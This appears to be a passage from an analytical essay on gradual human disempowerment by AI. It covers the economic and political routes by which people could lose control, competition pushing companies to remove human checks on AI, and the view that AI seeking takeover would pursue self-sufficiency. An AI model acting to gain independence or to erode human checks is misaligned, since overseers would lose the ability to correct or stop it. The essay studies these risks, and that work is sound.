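According to this argument, the economy serves people because they have money to spend, which they mostly earn by doing useful work. Thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas help supply a customer's coffee, for example, because she can pay for it. About 70 per cent of US economic output goes to consumer spending, and about 60 per cent pays for labour. If AI does the work instead, people lose their main source of income, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

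Governments similarly depend on people. They need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily. This has given even harsh rulers some reason to educate people and listen to them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues say culture also depends on people, because even harmful ideas have so far spread only through living people.

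People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to weaken as well. For example, a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

Each step towards this outcome could be profitable for whoever takes it. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can save $1 million by removing human checks on its AI, and each removal does $20,000 of harm to every company by making AI harder to correct. If all of them remove their checks, each saves $1 million but suffers $20 million of harm. Every manager could foresee this and still remove the checks, because doing so leaves their own company $980,000 better off whatever the others do.

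A law that applied to all of them would solve the problem, and people would have good reason to demand one. But Kulveit and colleagues think a failure in one system would make the others harder to repair. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it more likely that AI will replace them.

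Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, output grows quickly, and people may be richer than today but lose most of their say over what the economy does. They may not notice the loss because they are prosperous. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

*Position* (2026), which argues for taxes on AI use, compares this future to states that depend mainly on oil revenue. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which use oil money to provide extensive public services but give their citizens little political power. They are closer to relative disempowerment. Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, but it was already democratic when it found oil, and it still taxes its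 workers.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts the argument and asks how countries that can't agree to pause AI development could agree on the much harder step of limiting its use. The essay quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who thought that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away because robots are difficult to build, but that an irreversible loss of control could come within one to five years.

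The gradual accounts also assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in its critique of them. The pauses of 2026 were much too short to test this assumption.

### Ownership, votes and law

One reply is that people would keep their legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal responsibility for what AI agents do, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax the profits and share them with people who lose their jobs.

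*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that depending on AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People routinely hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back. For example, a city that lets AI run its buses is in no danger of permanent disempowerment if the council can still cancel the contract.

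This definition seems right, but it could be hard to tell whether a particular power is still real. A parliament might keep the legal right to shut down an AI system for decades after the country became unable to feed itself without it. Its members would discover this only when they considered using the right.

Barnett, who defined continuous takeoff and later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, thinks people could lose power without suffering for it. He objects to AI systems seizing power by force but thinks a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral. AI systems might gain legal rights and take over jobs by doing them better. People would live on dividends, welfare, gifts from family or the sale of assets, as many retired people do now. He also thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and that faster AI progress could save billions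 of lives through better medicine.

Barnett compared people in this future to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost power as a class but did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people became much better off. He also argued that the law already protects each of us, even though each of us is far weaker than everyone else combined. One critic asked in reply whether chimpanzees could have protected their habitat from humans by making a law.

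The law's protection depends on the people and institutions that enforce it. So far, they have needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would keep protecting people once that need ended. AI systems might have their own reasons to uphold property rights, such as wanting to trade safely with one another, but those reasons might not cover people's property.

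Beren, an AI researcher, also uses the aristocracy as an example but concludes that owning capital may not keep people in control. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the wealth and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, even in countries that stayed peaceful. The best returns came from new factories and railways, often owned by people outside the old landowning class. An AI boom might similarly create valuable assets that existing owners could not easily buy.

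He adds that even a small leak would eventually matter. If a fraction *f* of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 1 per cent, the share falls to about 37 per cent after 100 rounds, and if *f* is 50 per cent, it falls to about 3 per cent after five. Beren thinks the owners' part of each round's gains in today's economy is probably below half. But today's newcomers are also people, so we can infer little from that figure about how much would go to AI systems. If the law prevented AI systems from owning anything, *f* might be zero.

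Different investment returns could have the same effect. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of all wealth, and their investments grow by 20 per cent a year while people's grow by 10 per cent. After about 53 years, AI systems would own as much as people, but people would be about 150 times richer than at the start. Barnett could cite that gain in wealth, and Beren the speed at which people were losing control.

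Even if people still owned all the companies, they might have little control over them. Shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know the business better than they do. Beren expects that knowledge gap to be much larger if AI systems ran the companies. He thinks people could pass a practical point of no return while they still owned most of the economy.

He doesn't expect this to be quick or necessarily harmful. The transition could last decades or centuries, and he thinks people's living standards would probably rise during it and their political power would outlast their economic power. To keep humans in control in the long run, he would prevent the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. He sees little direct profit in building such systems on purpose, so a law against them might cost little. But he warns that competition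 could produce them by accident, as companies give their systems a little more freedom each year.

### When nobody knows whether people are still needed

Governments could respond more easily if they knew how much AI still depended on people. In the ambiguous period that Cotra expects, they wouldn't know whether AI still needed its last human workers.

A factory's operators could test whether it still needs people by sending the workers home for a while and seeing what breaks. But if a fault that only people can repair occurs about once every five years, a three-month trial would miss it about 95 per cent of the time. If the factory had a year's supply of a part that only people can make, the trial would miss that dependence too. The factory might then appear independent even though it would eventually fail without people.

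People could also make the opposite mistake of thinking workers are essential because they do a job every day, even though robots elsewhere could already do it. A union or government that relied on the workers' power to strike would discover this only when they went on strike.

The uncertainty would make it harder to agree on a response. Suppose a law required countries to stop expanding AI once it could survive without people. Companies could point to the workers they still employed, critics could say AI no longer needed those workers, and both might be sincere. If the ambiguous period lasted two years and the argument lasted three, AI would be self-sufficient before the law took effect.

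A government could instead look for particular steps towards independence. Cotra thinks that an AI trying to take over in the near future would probably try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. These might include robots making their own spare parts, or a data centre acquiring its own power supply and repair machines. Ordinary companies would have good commercial reasons to take the same steps, so an inspector would also have to find out who had ordered them and whether people could still reverse them.
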